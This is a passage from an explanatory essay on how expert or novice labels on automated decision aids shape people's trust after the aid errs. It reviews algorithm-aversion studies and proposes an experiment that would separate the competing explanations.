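People can correct an aid's mistake when the target is obvious, so the mistake itself does little harm. It does more harm if people lose trust in the aid and then reject its advice on difficult images that they cannot judge for themselves. Their reaction is reasonable if an aid that fails at easy cases will also fail at hard ones, but a machine's strengths can differ from a person's. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggested telling users about an aid's specific limitations, so that they could better judge when the aid was more accurate than they were.

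These experiments did not compare expert and novice labels. An expert label might make easy errors more damaging, since an expert should not miss what a layperson can see. Madhavan's suggestion about low expectations implies the opposite, that easy errors do more damage to a novice-labelled aid.

Both suggestions can follow from the same reasoning about evidence. Suppose a good aid misses an obvious knife 1 time in 100 and a poor one misses it 40 times in 100. One such miss then divides the odds that the aid is good by 40.

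| Belief that the aid is good | Before the easy miss | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice label | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| Expert label, believed fairly strongly | 90% | 18% | 72 points |
| Expert label, believed very strongly | 99% | 71% | 28 points |

After an error, the expert-labelled aid loses more trust than the novice-labelled one if people are fairly sure of the expert claim, and less if they are nearly certain of it. How firmly people believe the label therefore matters as much as its content. In both cases in the table, the expert-labelled aid stays ahead after a single miss. It would fall behind only if it made more easy errors than the novice-labelled aid, which an experiment with identical aids rules out, or if people treated its easy errors as stronger evidence against it.

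People may think that a competent aid in early development could still occasionally miss an obvious knife, but that a competent finished product could not. If so, the same miss would lower the odds that the aid is competent by a larger factor when the aid is labelled an expert.

### Bad advice from machines and from people

If people punish machines more than humans for errors, a likely cause is their high expectations of machines, which an expert label might raise further. The best-known evidence from research on advice-taking is Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017). According to a press release, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), participants made 14 forecasts about scheduling operating rooms with help from either an "advanced computer system" or a person experienced in operating room management, and the seventh piece of advice was bad.

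Participants' use of the human and computer advisers did not differ in general, but after the bad advice they reduced their use of the computer significantly more. They also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either. They may therefore have been making allowances for someone like themselves as well as holding the computer to a higher standard.

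Both descriptions suggested competence, so the result, like Madhavan's comparison of expert machines with expert humans, does not show that an expert machine loses more from errors than a novice one.

Later experiments also don't consistently find that people reduce their use of advice more after a machine's error than after a human's. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had participants forecast river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags. Participants received identical advice, labelled as coming from either "an algorithm" or "an expert". It was very bad in the first of ten rounds, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens, and good in the other nine. Use of the algorithm's advice did not fall more than use of the expert's immediately after the error, and it rose more over the later rounds.

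The difference may be partly because Leffrang and colleagues displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see from the start that one bad forecast was unusual. Prahl and Van Swol's participants had only six earlier pieces of advice to compare a bad one with. The river experiment was also small, with 42 people in the algorithm group and 45 in the human group. By the approximation used for the luggage groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

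Schultze, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, doubts that algorithm aversion occurs in experiments where people make an estimate, see advice and revise it. He says most such studies find no difference or a preference for the algorithm, and the few that find aversion have methodological problems. He ran a preregistered study designed to make aversion as likely as possible, and people still preferred the algorithm's advice. If people do not reliably penalise machines more than humans for errors, a general intolerance of machine error is a weak explanation for how they respond to errors by expert-labelled aids.

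People can also learn to prefer an adviser whose advice is usually better, even if it is worse on average. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants. In four of them, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries with unknown odds, after receiving conflicting advice from a human and an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the lottery with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the one that paid better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser favoured the lottery that usually paid better, and this often overturned their initial preference for a human or an algorithm.

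The lottery results suggest that a label's influence can be temporary if people see enough outcomes. They also suggest that people can lose trust in a valuable aid if it is often wrong. For example, if a luggage aid raises many false alarms to catch a few weapons, people may come to prefer one that is usually right because it usually says the bag is harmless. An expert label would not necessarily prevent this, since the lottery participants learned from results rather than credentials. The strength of the effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often, which is hard when errors go unnoticed.

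### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The basic experiment would test the same aid under expert and novice labels, at two or more levels of accuracy, with feedback after every trial. In their simplest forms, the four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Aid that is right 70% of the time | Aid that is right 90% of the time | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
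| Averaging | Labels converge | Labels converge | The gap shrinks steadily as trials accumulate |
| Contrast | Expert label falls behind | Expert label falls behind | Satisfaction reverses even if estimates of accuracy do not |
| Refuted claim | Expert label falls behind | Expert label stays ahead | Sudden drops in individual users' trust |
| Easy errors | Depends on which cases the aid gets wrong | Depends on which cases the aid gets wrong | Trust drops after errors the user could see |

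Before the first trial, researchers would need to ask how accurate people expect the aid to be and how sure they are. A single trust rating cannot distinguish a firm expectation of 90% from a guess that a few errors could overturn. A better measure would be to have people divide 100 points among several possible accuracies. If people are averaging, their points should gather gradually around the true figure. If refutation is the explanation, many people in the expert-label group should start with most of their points on the highest accuracies and later move them to the lowest.

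During the session, researchers should ask about expected accuracy separately from satisfaction. They could pay people for correctly predicting how many of the next 20 diagnoses will be right, which gives them a reason to set their disappointment aside. If the expert-labelled aid scores lower than the novice-labelled one on satisfaction but not on these predictions, contrast is the better explanation. If it scores lower on both, people do believe it is less accurate.

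To identify easy errors, researchers would need participants to answer before seeing the aid's answer. The researchers could then make the aid err on easy images for half of each label group and on difficult images for the other half, while keeping the total number of errors the same. If easy errors cause the crossover, it should appear only in the half that saw easy errors. Researchers would also need to count misses and false alarms separately.

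The content of the labels matters too. One expert label could give only the developer's reputation, while another could also state an accuracy of 95%. Errors can contradict a stated figure more directly, so under the refuted-claim explanation, the aid with the second label should lose more trust. A questionnaire on all-or-none thinking would also help, because people who score high on it should be the most likely to go from trusting an expert-labelled aid to dismissing it.

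Finally, researchers would have to look at individuals as well as group averages. If each person stops trusting the aid abruptly but at a different moment, the average will decline smoothly and look like gradual learning. The average compliance rates from the luggage, radar and warehouse experiments therefore do not show whether everyone became a little more doubtful or some people gave up on the aid completely while the rest did not change.
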